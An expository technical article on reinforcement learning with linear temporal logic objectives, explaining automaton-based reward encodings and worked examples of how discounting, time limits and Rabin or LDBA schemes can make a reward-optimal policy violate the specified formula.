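# Rewards built from linear temporal logic: how discounting and finite horizons let an optimal policy violate the formula

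## From a temporal-logic formula to a reward

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of states, such as "the robot never enters the hazard" or "the robot keeps returning to its charger". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Researchers now also use it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to behave by trial and error. A reinforcement-learning algorithm normally needs a numerical reward at each step and searches for the behaviour with the largest total. A formula is often easier to write and check than a reward that captures what one wants, but the algorithm still needs numbers, so someone has to translate the formula into a reward. The translation can change which behaviour ranks best, so an agent can earn the largest possible reward and still violate a formula it could have satisfied.

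### Environments, policies and formulas

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history and may randomise; a memoryless policy uses only the current state. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe a learner that is given the states and actions but not the probabilities, and can only step a simulator forward or reset it to the start.

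Each state carries a label, the set of basic facts that are true there, such as *hazard* or *goal*. A policy that runs forever therefore produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that sequence. Formulas combine the basic facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). Write w for the sequence and w[i:] for what remains after dropping its first i labels. Then:

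- w satisfies a basic fact p if p belongs to the first label of w;
- w satisfies X φ if w[1:] satisfies φ;
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is some j ≥ 0 such that w[j:] satisfies ψ, and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k < j.

Two more operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for *true* U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ.

Four short formulas show most of the variety. G ¬hazard means that the agent never enters the hazard. F goal means that it reaches the goal at some point. FG upright means that something stays upright from some moment on. GF charge means that the agent visits the charger infinitely often. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that the first three match the standard control exercises of keeping a pole balanced on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and swinging up a pendulum and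 holding it there. The order of the operators matters, because a pendulum that keeps swinging up and falling down forever satisfies GF upright but violates FG upright.

Because the environment is random, the same policy can satisfy a formula on one run and violate it on another. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that the infinite run it produces satisfies the formula. The learner's task is to find a policy that maximizes this probability.

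### What a finite part of a run can settle

Rewards arrive step by step, and only a finite part of the run has happened at any step, so it matters which formulas a finite part can decide. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a finite prefix definitive if every infinite continuation of it gives the formula the same truth value. F goal is true once the agent reaches the goal, and G ¬hazard is false once it enters the hazard, whatever happens afterwards. No finite prefix can establish that F goal is false or that G ¬hazard is true, because a run that has not yet reached the goal may still do so, and a run that has stayed safe for a million steps may enter the hazard on the next.

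Yang and colleagues use Zohar Manna and Pnueli's 1987 classification of formulas, and three of its classes matter most here. In a guarantee formula, such as F goal, every satisfying run has a finite prefix that confirms the formula. In a safety formula, such as G ¬hazard, every violating run has a finite prefix that refutes it. A finitary formula belongs to both classes, and there is a fixed number H such that the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. An example is a ∧ X a, which means that a holds now and at the next step. "a holds for 100 steps" is also finitary, although writing it in plain LTL takes a conjunction of a hundred terms.

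GF charge is neither a safety nor a guarantee formula. After any finite prefix, the formula is true if the agent charges at every later step and false if it never charges again. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses this pair of continuations to show that no prefix decides a formula of this form. The same argument works for FG upright, with *upright* in place of *charge*. Such formulas are common. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), most liveness formulas, which no finite prefix can refute, may also lack prefixes that confirm them.

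An observer who knows the environment can sometimes reach the missing verdict. In an example from Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a system can produce a reset signal or an error, but never both, so an observer who knows this and sees the reset can conclude that no error will ever come. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities usually cannot draw such a conclusion. Another option is to switch to LTLf, a variant of LTL that treats the last step of a finite sequence as the end of the run. Amjad and colleagues object that in monitoring, the behaviour continues after the observation ends.

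A formula like GF charge never comes true at a particular moment, so the reward function has to reward signs of progress.

### The usual encoding on a small example

Alur and colleagues describe a recipe that most papers in the field follow. The recipe is to translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards so that their sum "(roughly)" captures acceptance by the automaton, and run a standard learning algorithm on the result. Because the sum captures acceptance only roughly, a policy that maximizes it can violate the formula.

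For example, suppose an agent controls a motor with a rod that either hangs or stands upright. The rod starts out hanging, and the agent can *push* or *hold*. Pushing a hanging rod brings it upright with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it hanging. Pushing an upright rod knocks it down, and holding leaves the rod as it is. The formula is FG upright. The best policy is to push until the rod stands, then hold forever. A push eventually succeeds, so the satisfaction probability is 1.

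The first step is to build an automaton, which reads one label per step and moves among finitely many states. A Büchi automaton has some accepting states and accepts a run if an accepting state recurs infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains why nondeterministic Büchi automata fit badly with random environments. They can have several possible moves for the same label, and the right choice may depend on what happens later, information that no policy has. Deterministic Büchi automata avoid this choice but cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG upright. The limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) is a compromise, which *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) traces to work by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis on checking probabilistic systems.

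An LDBA has two parts. All the accepting states are in the second part, and no path leads back to the first. In the construction common in reinforcement learning, both parts are deterministic, and jumps from the first to the second use up no label. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that the only choice left is when to jump.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a three-state automaton for a formula of the form FG upright. The automaton waits in state 0, whatever the labels are, until the agent jumps to state 1, which is accepting. The agent may jump at any time, and by jumping it guesses that *upright* will hold forever from then on. The first label after the jump that does not contain *upright* sends the automaton to state 2, a dead end. GF charge needs no jump, since its automaton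 can enter an accepting state each time the agent charges.

Deterministic Rabin automata can also express every LTL formula, and early work used them. Their acceptance condition is harder to turn into a reward because it also lists states that may be visited only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues show that rewards taken directly from this condition can lead the learner away from the best policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) prefers LDBAs for their smaller size and simpler acceptance condition. Size is probably the weaker reason, since the translation from full LTL to an LDBA can itself be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

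The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each product state pairs an environment state with an automaton state, and the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton state but doesn't change the rod's state. Under the convention of Voloshin and colleagues, the automaton reads the label of the state the environment has just entered. For the rod, this gives the following product states, with the basic reward of 1 at every accepting state and 0 elsewhere.

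| Rod | Automaton state | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hanging | 0 | the agent has not jumped yet | 0 |
| upright | 0 | the agent has not jumped yet | 0 |
| hanging | 1 | the agent has just jumped, with the rod still down | 1 |
| upright | 1 | the agent has jumped, and the bet is holding | 1 |
| either | 2 | the bet has failed | 0 |

The learner can simulate this product without knowing any probabilities by taking a step in the real environment, reading the label and updating the automaton, which it knows completely. The product also supplies any memory the formula requires. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) restate the standard result that an optimal memoryless policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy that is optimal for the formula in the original environment. This holds only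 for LDBAs from suitable constructions, which Hahn and colleagues specify.

In the product, satisfying the formula means visiting accepting states infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues describe this using end components, which are sets of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is the highest probability of entering and never leaving an end component where every run is accepting. For the rod, the upright state with automaton state 1 and the action *hold* together form such a component.

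The last step is to add up the rewards, but a plain sum doesn't work. Every run that satisfies the formula collects infinitely many rewards, so any policy with a satisfaction probability above zero has an infinite expected total. A policy that succeeds one time in a hundred therefore ties with one that always succeeds. The common remedies are a discount and a time limit. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With a time limit, the total stops after a fixed number of steps. Both remedies make the total finite, but they also make it depend on when the rewards come, which doesn't affect whether FG upright is true.

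### Loopholes

A patient policy for the rod pushes until the rod stands, then jumps, then holds. An eager policy jumps at once, while the rod still hangs, and then pushes. If the first push succeeds, the eager policy holds the rod up forever and satisfies the formula. If it fails, the automaton goes to its dead end, and no later action in the product can satisfy the formula. So the eager policy satisfies the formula with probability 1/2, and the patient policy does so with probability 1.

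The eager policy starts collecting reward sooner, though. Its expected discounted total is γ + ½γ²/(1 − γ). The patient policy's total is γ/(1 − γ) times (γ/2)/(1 − γ/2), where the last factor is the average discount for the time spent waiting for a push to succeed. At γ = 0.9 the patient policy earns about 7.36 and the eager policy 4.95. At γ = 0.5 the patient policy earns only 0.33 and the eager policy 0.75. The two totals are equal at γ ≈ 0.764, and below that value the best policy for the reward avoidably fails half the time. A time limit has a similar effect near the end of an episode. With three steps left, no discount and the rod still hanging, jumping at once earns 2 on average, while pushing first earns at most 1.75.

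The eager policy at γ = 0.5 is a loophole, meaning a policy that is optimal for the encoded reward but does not maximise the satisfaction probability. The encoded reward here includes the rule for adding up rewards over time, so the same state rewards can create a loophole under one discount factor but not another.

Alur and colleagues define optimality-preserving translations, which rule out loopholes. Such a translation computes a new objective from the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and the formula. Every policy that is optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), which adapts the definition to average rewards, stresses that the translation may not depend on these probabilities because they are generally unknown. A policy that is optimal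 for the formula need not be optimal for the new objective, so the reward may favour some of these policies over others, such as those that reach the goal quickly.

The rod example needs a large γ, but Hahn and colleagues describe a choice between two policies that needs a small one. The first policy is certain to reach an accepting transition every ten steps. The second reaches one at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches one. The first is more likely to satisfy the formula. But if both start collecting reward at once, the first has an expected discounted total of 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) and the second has 0.5/(1 − γ), which is larger for every γ above about one half. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 1.54 for the first and 5 for the second.

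A policy can also violate the formula on some runs without exploiting a loophole. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes a grid in which the agent must pass a gate that sends it down or right at random. The agent can satisfy the formula only if it is sent right. The highest possible satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of being sent right, and even the best policy fails on the other runs. The test for a loophole compares a policy's satisfaction probability with the highest the environment allows, which in this grid is below 1.

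### When the reward is right and the behaviour is still wrong

A loophole is a fault in the reward, because the policy that maximises the reward is the wrong one. An agent can also go wrong when the optimal policy is right. Many algorithms compute a value for each action, the best total still possible after taking it, and pick an action with the highest value instead of comparing whole policies. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this fails. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, each of which leads directly to the state with the same number. The formula is "eventually reach state 1", and a run scores 1 if it does so and 0 if it does not, with no discount for delay. From state 0, both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes action 0 can still move to state 1 afterwards. An agent that starts in state 0 and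 always breaks the tie in favour of action 0 stays there forever and scores 0. This is not a loophole, because the values and the optimum of the score are correct and the agent's policy is not optimal for the score, so the score is not what needs fixing.

The computed values can also be wrong. Algorithms usually find values by solving the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it. Xuan and colleagues consider an agent that can go either to an accepting state, where it stays, or to a dead end. If there is no discount outside accepting states, the equation for the dead end reduces to V = V, which every number solves. The true value is 0, but an algorithm that settled on 2 would send the agent to the dead end, because the accepting state has a value of only 1.

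A learner can also fail because it has too little experience. Yang and colleagues describe two environments in which an agent waits in a starting state and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. The formula is F goal, and always choosing the right action satisfies it with probability 1. But until the agent has seen at least one transition out of the starting state, it cannot tell which environment it is in, and its choice is no better than chance. The probability of having seen no such transition after N attempts is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37 per cent for p = 0.001 and a thousand attempts. Since the learner does not know p, it cannot work out how many attempts would be enough. This prevents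 a PAC guarantee, which is a promise that after a bounded number of samples the learned policy is very probably close to optimal.

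## How ordinary discounting changes the best policy

Even with correct values and unlimited experience, a learner will settle on the wrong policy if the reward makes that policy optimal. The eager policy for the rod showed that discounting can cause this. Ordinary discounting favours quick success over likely success, gives little weight to distant violations, and rewards frequent visits to accepting states more than rare ones. Raising γ towards 1 corrects the first two effects but strengthens the preference for frequent visits.

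### Haste

Suppose the formula is F goal and γ is 0.99. At a fork, the agent can take a long route that always reaches the goal after 100 steps, or a short route that reaches it in one step with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in a dead end. If the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival, the long route is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the short route is worth 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40. The policy that maximizes this reward therefore takes the short route and fails 60 per cent of the time, although the long route never fails.

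Assigning the reward through an automaton gives the same ranking. When the agent reaches the goal, the automaton for F goal enters an accepting state and stays there, so the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This multiplies both values by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, giving 36.6 and 39.6.

Suppose one route takes m steps and succeeds with probability p, and another takes n steps and always succeeds. The first has the higher expected discounted reward when pγᵐ > γⁿ, which means p > γⁿ⁻ᵐ. At γ = 0.99, discounting halves a reward about every 69 steps, so a route that succeeds half the time beats one that always succeeds but takes 69 steps longer.

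A discount factor of 0.99 ranks the two routes as if each step had a 1 per cent chance of ending the run. If runs did end this way, the long route would succeed only 37 per cent of the time and the short route would be the better choice, but the formula is about runs that never end.

### Postponed harm

For G ¬hazard, the obvious encoding is a penalty of 1 when the agent first enters the hazard. Suppose the agent chooses between a corridor and a crossing. The corridor is safe for 499 steps but leads into the hazard at step 500, with no way out. The crossing carries a 1 per cent risk of the hazard now and is safe forever afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, for the corridor and 0.01 for the crossing. The best policy for the reward therefore takes the corridor and satisfies the formula with probability 0, although the crossing would satisfy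 it with probability 0.99.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both policies' expected discounted penalties by the same factor. Rewarding the agent with 1 for every safe step, as the automaton encoding does, doesn't help either, because the corridor still earns more than the crossing, about 99.3 compared with 99.0.

The example depends on the choice being final. If the agent could still make the crossing from inside the corridor, the best policy would wait until the last moment and then cross, because by then the alternative is a certain penalty one step away. It would then satisfy the formula with probability 0.99. Likewise, at the fork in the previous example, an agent that could retry the short route after a failure would lose little by trying it first. Discounting is most harmful in environments with irreversible choices, which is also where safety formulas matter most.

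### Frequency

GF charge sets no limit on the time between visits, but discounted reward depends on that time, as in the earlier choice between a sure visit every ten steps and a gamble on a visit at every step. Voloshin and colleagues give a similar choice between two actions, where the gamble succeeds with probability α. Action A leads directly to an accepting state, to which the agent then returns every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Action A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and action B with probability α.

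If we count time from arrival, A earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which is 1/(1 − γ²), and B earns α(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is α/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 50.3 and B is worth 60. The best policy for the reward therefore chooses B and has a 40 per cent chance of failing the formula, although choosing A would satisfy it for certain. Randomising between the actions can't do better than B, because the value of a mixture lies between the two values.

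To find where B starts to win, write 1 − γ² as (1 − γ)(1 + γ). Then

α/(1 − γ) > 1/((1 − γ)(1 + γ)) exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ).

The threshold is about 0.503 at γ = 0.99 and 0.667 at γ = 0.5. Voloshin and colleagues give it as 1/2 for every γ, but 1/2 is its limit as γ approaches 1. For example, at γ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, A has a value of 1.33 and B has a value of 1.2, so the optimal policy takes the right action. Their conclusion still holds, because for any α strictly between 1/2 and 1 there are discount factors close to 1 at which B has the higher value.

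The result is called "catastrophic myopic behavior", but the name is slightly misleading. Myopia usually means giving too little weight to the distant future, and a larger γ usually fixes it. Here a larger γ makes the error more likely. With α = 0.6, maximizing the reward leads to the right action only when γ is below 2/3.

Longer gaps between visits make the error worse. If A brings the agent back to the accepting state every k steps, its value is 1/(1 − γᵏ), and B has a higher value when α exceeds (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵏ). This threshold tends to 1/k as γ approaches 1. If the agent visits a charger every 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.016. The best policy for the reward would then choose B even if B failed 98% of the time and A was certain to succeed.

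### Raising the discount factor

The table gives the break-even probability for each of the three examples. For haste, it is the success rate above which the one-step route beats the 100-step route that always succeeds. For postponed harm, it is the immediate risk above which a certain violation at step 500 scores better. For frequency, it is the success rate above which B beats A. If the reward ranked policies by their satisfaction probability, every entry would be 1.

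| γ | Haste | Postponed harm | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 0.370 | 0.0066 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.606 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.500 |

Haste disappears as γ approaches 1. Let T be the step at which the agent reaches the goal. With a single reward on arrival, a policy's value is the expected value of γᵀ, where runs that never arrive count as 0. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this value never exceeds the satisfaction probability, but it rises towards that probability as γ approaches 1 because γᵀ tends to 1 on every run that arrives.

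A finite product MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and at least one of them is optimal for the discounted reward. Among those that do not maximise the satisfaction probability, the runner-up is the one that comes closest. Once γ is large enough for the value of a policy that does maximise it to exceed the runner-up's satisfaction probability, no inferior policy can be optimal. At the fork, the runner-up succeeds with probability 0.4, and the long route overtakes it at γ ≈ 0.991.

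The same reasoning works for G ¬hazard if T is the step of the first violation and γᵀ is a penalty. As γ approaches 1, each policy's penalty rises towards its probability of violating the formula. The corridor's penalty goes to 1, while the crossing's stays at 0.01. The crossing has the lower penalty only when γ is above a threshold that also happens to be about 0.991.

But the required γ depends on the environment. If the long route took 1,000 steps instead of 100, a γ of 0.999 would no longer be enough. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't work out how large γ has to be. General bounds exist, but they are extreme. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, quote one for Blackwell-optimal policies, which are policies that remain optimal for every γ above some threshold.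 If the MDP has n states, and its transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most M, the threshold is at most

1 − 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²)).

For four states and fractions with numerators and denominators up to 10, this worst-case bound guarantees the right ordering only once γ is within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1. In most environments, including the fork, γ can be much further from 1, but someone who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment has little else to rely on.

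There is no threshold for γ above which the frequency of visits to accepting states stops mattering. The discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ is a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over longer stretches of the run. For a memoryless policy in a finite MDP, this average tends to the expected long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends in accepting states.

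For F goal, G ¬hazard and FG upright, with the automata described so far, this fraction is 1 on a run that satisfies the formula and 0 on a run that violates it. Its expected value is therefore the satisfaction probability, so a large enough γ gives the right policy. For GF charge, two runs that both satisfy the formula can have very different fractions. In the example of Voloshin and colleagues, the expected fraction is 1/2 under A and α under B, so when α is above 1/2, B wrongly ranks above A even in the limit.

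These requirements on γ can also conflict within one environment. Suppose the formula is GF charge and the agent starts at random in one of two situations. In the first, a 100-step route always leads to a charger where the agent can stay, and a one-step route leads to such a charger with probability 0.4. In the second, the agent chooses between A and B with α = 0.6. A policy that maximises the satisfaction probability must choose correctly in both. This requires γ above 0.99 in the first situation and below 0.67 in the second, so no discount factor works with a reward of 1 at accepting states. Alur and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which also covers more elaborate discounted rewards.

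Maximising the long-run average instead of the discounted total doesn't remove the problem either, because the scaled total converges to that average. Maximising the average can work if the environment rules out the gamble. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, report that their average-reward method is more effective than competing discounted methods across a range of benchmarks. Their convergence guarantee applies to absolute liveness formulas in communicating environments. An absolute liveness formula remains true when any finite beginning is added to a satisfying run, which holds for GF charge but not for G ¬hazard. In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so action B would be impossible because its dead end has no way out.

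### A reward from a Rabin automaton

These problems were not obvious to the people who first designed such rewards. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often.

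Each pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) gets its own reward function on the product MDP, with a positive reward in Gᵢ, a negative reward in Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm maximises the ordinary discounted total reward for each pair separately, which gives one policy per pair. It then checks which product states recur under each policy to determine whether any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Sadigh and colleagues state a theorem about this procedure. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies it with probability 1, provided γ and the penalty are large enough. Intuitively, a γ close to 1 makes the agent visit Gᵢ infinitely often, and a heavy penalty stops it from visiting Bᵢ infinitely often. When no policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, they make no such claim and rely on case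 studies in a grid world and a traffic network.

Hahn and colleagues refute the theorem with two small environments. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward, so they only need to find environments where the policies with the highest average reward fail the formula.

One of their environments has four cells. The agent starts in a plain cell, and the formula G ¬blue ∧ GF green requires it to keep returning to green cells and never enter the blue one. One action is certain to satisfy the formula and gives an accepting transition every second step. The other leads with probability p to a green cell where every step is accepting, and otherwise to the blue cell. When p is above 1/2, the second action has the higher average reward. This is the frequency distortion, with p in the role of α. The formula needs only one Rabin pair, and the set B in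 that pair is empty, so there is no penalty to increase. Raising γ only brings the total closer to the average reward, which for these values of p is higher for the wrong policy.

Their other environment is a 2×2 grid. In every cell the agent can *rest*, which leaves it where it is, or *go*, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The two neighbours of the starting cell are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The formula requires the agent to eventually stay forever in g₀ or stay forever in g₁, and never to enter the forbidden corner. The agent can easily satisfy the formula by choosing *go* once, which takes it to one of the two neighbours, and then *rest* forever.

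The Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each of the two ways to succeed, and each reward function rewards only one of them. Suppose the agent is learning from the reward for g₀ and its first move takes it to g₁. Staying there satisfies the formula but earns no reward, so the best policy is to leave. The agent may then return to the start and try again, or it may land in the forbidden corner.

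With p = 1/2, let x be the probability that this policy eventually settles in g₀. It gets there at once with probability 1/2 and returns to the start after two moves with probability 1/4, so x = 1/2 + x/4, which gives x = 2/3. The reward for g₁ also gives 2/3. For general p, the two probabilities are 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p), both below 1 when 0 < p < 1. Neither policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, so the procedure does not find the trivial policy that does.

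This failure comes from committing to one pair before the agent knows where it will land, not from haste, postponed harm or frequency. It would remain even if the learner had no discount and could compute the exact probability of satisfying each pair. An LDBA avoids it because the agent can wait in the first part of the automaton until it sees which neighbour it has reached, and then make the matching jump. The failure in the environment with the blue cell has a different cause, since the reward fails there even though the formula already has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

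### A reward from an LDBA

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening use an LDBA and keep the ordinary discount in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their automaton may have several accepting sets, and the agent must visit each of them infinitely often. The algorithm keeps a list of the accepting states that the agent still has to visit in the current round. Reaching a state on the list earns a fixed positive reward, and every other step earns 0. When the agent visits an accepting set, the algorithm removes that set from the list, and it resets the list when the round is complete. This stops the agent from collecting reward by returning to one accepting set while ignoring the others.

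They claim that the policy with the highest expected discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, because "the only source of reward is the satisfaction of the property". In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) extend the approach to environments in which the labels are also random, and conclude that the learned policy maximises the satisfaction probability asymptotically.

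Ordinary discounting can make the best policy violate the formula, because the agent earns reward for visits to accepting states, and a run can make many such visits and still violate the formula. Hahn and colleagues built a test model for a different reward scheme that shows this. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where no more are possible, so it violates the formula. The second has none until its end, where they continue forever. If each chain takes n steps and each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the discounted total is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) for the first chain and γⁿ/(1 − γ) for the second. The first chain therefore earns more whenever γⁿ is below 1/2, which at γ = 0.99 means a chain of 69 steps or more.

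The theorem in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, as stated, sets no minimum for γ, so this example and the fork with the long and short routes each refute it. Setting γ close to 1 would repair the policy in both examples. It would not help with the green and blue cells, where the frequency distortion persists however close to 1 γ is.

*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes*, from 2020, also relies on that environment. Hahn and colleagues describe the 2019 paper's constant discount as "not technically correct", citing their own earlier work and a paper by Bozkurt and colleagues instead of constructing a new counterexample. They add that the method usually works and gives good results in practice.

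Their experiments partly support this. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on eleven models with four reward schemes. The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and uses an ordinary discount. They searched over learning settings with γ set to 0.99999, which took 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of processor time, and kept the settings with the highest estimated values for each scheme. With these settings, the simple scheme produced policies within 1 per cent of the highest possible satisfaction probability on all eleven models. But it was the slowest of the four schemes on ten of them. On one grid it took 20.7 seconds, compared with 0.46 for a scheme that discounts only at accepting transitions.

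The eleven models included the one with the green and blue cells, with p = 0.9. Under the simple reward, the gamble in this model is worth about 90,000 and the certain option about 50,000. Yet the learned policy chose the certain option and satisfied the formula with probability 1. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not converged to the policy that maximises the reward. With γ so close to 1, the true values are very large, and the estimates need much more training to reach them. The good result on this model therefore came from incomplete learning, because a policy that maximised the reward would have taken the gamble and entered the blue cell one time in ten.

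## Why no discounted reward works in every environment

Most of the failures so far involved one simple reward, a fixed amount at every accepting state. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, however elaborate, can avoid such failures in every environment, even when the formula is as simple as F b ("eventually reach b").

The result applies to reward machines, which are finite automata that run alongside the environment. At each step, a reward machine reads the latest transition, moves to a new internal state and gives a reward that can depend on both. It can therefore reward a first visit to a place differently from a second. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one internal state.

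### Choosing the reward before the probabilities

The theorem concerns one particular choice of states, actions, starting state and labels. For every reward machine and every discount factor γ below 1, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is optimal for the discounted reward but not for F b.

In an optimality-preserving translation, the designer may therefore tailor the reward to the states, actions and labels, but has to choose it before learning the probabilities. The theorem does not rule out a good discounted reward for an environment whose probabilities are known. A designer who knew them could compute an optimal policy for the formula and give the agent a reward of 1 for every step on which it follows that policy.

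The proof uses an environment with four states: a start, a goal labelled b, a waiting state and a dead end. The agent's choice of action matters only at the start. Action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to the dead end. Action a₂ leads to the waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step and otherwise stays where it is. If q is above 0, however small, the agent eventually reaches the goal, so a₂ satisfies F b with probability 1. If q is 0, a₂ never satisfies it.

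Suppose some reward machine and discount factor gave the right policy for all values of p and q. We can rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. We derive a contradiction in four steps.

1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. Now a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ never does, so the discounted total for going straight to the goal must exceed the total for waiting forever. Call the difference ε.
2. The rewards from step t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to any total. Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2.
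3. Raise q slightly above 0, but keep it so small that the agent is almost certain to be still waiting at step t. Up to then it collects the same rewards as an agent that waits forever, and the later rewards can make up only about half of the difference. So a₁ still has the higher total.
4. Lower p slightly below 1, by so little that a₁ keeps the higher total. The best policy for the reward now takes a₁ and satisfies the formula with probability p, although a₂ would satisfy it with probability 1.

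For example, take a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, with p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Relative to reaching the goal immediately with certainty, a₁ is worth 0.9 and a₂ about 0.50. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of a₂ to 0.99, which makes it the optimal choice. But in an environment with q = 0.00001, a₂ is worth only 0.09 even at that discount factor.

### Longer memory and safety formulas

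The proof also works when the machine has infinitely many internal states, because the second step only requires that the rewards stay within a fixed range and that γ is below 1. The result therefore also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

The result depends on rewards having a fixed range. A reward of γ⁻ᵀ for first reaching b at step T would cancel the discount exactly, so the expected total would equal the probability of reaching b. But at γ = 0.99, the reward would have to be about 23,000 for arriving at step 1,000, and it would grow without limit for later arrivals.

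Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts to safety formulas. For G ¬hazard, let a₁ lead to permanent safety with probability p and otherwise to the hazard. Let a₂ lead to a safe waiting state from which the agent enters the hazard with probability q at each step. When p and q are both 0, only a₂ satisfies the formula, so it must have the higher total reward. When both are slightly above 0, a₂ still has the higher total, but an agent that takes it is certain to enter the hazard eventually. The policy that maximizes the reward therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, while taking a₁ would satisfy it with probability p.

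Both versions of the proof work because a discounted total changes gradually with the transition probabilities, whereas the satisfaction probability can jump. In the safety example, the satisfaction probability of a₂ falls from 1 to 0 as soon as q is above 0. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong estimate of the probabilities is still nearly the best in the real environment, which is true of discounted rewards but not of safety formulas.

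A translation could also change the environment, for example by adding states or random jumps to the simulator. Several published schemes do this and give the right policy once some parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues also prove a limit on such schemes for safety formulas. If the new objective is robust, as a discounted reward is, the scheme cannot guarantee that near-optimal policies for that objective are also near-optimal for the formula. The proof assumes a bound on the number of real steps used to simulate each step of the altered environment.

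### Average reward and rare visits

The alternative is to judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. This is the limit, as t grows, of the expected average of the first t rewards, or the lower limit if that average does not converge. A finite delay, however long, does not change it.

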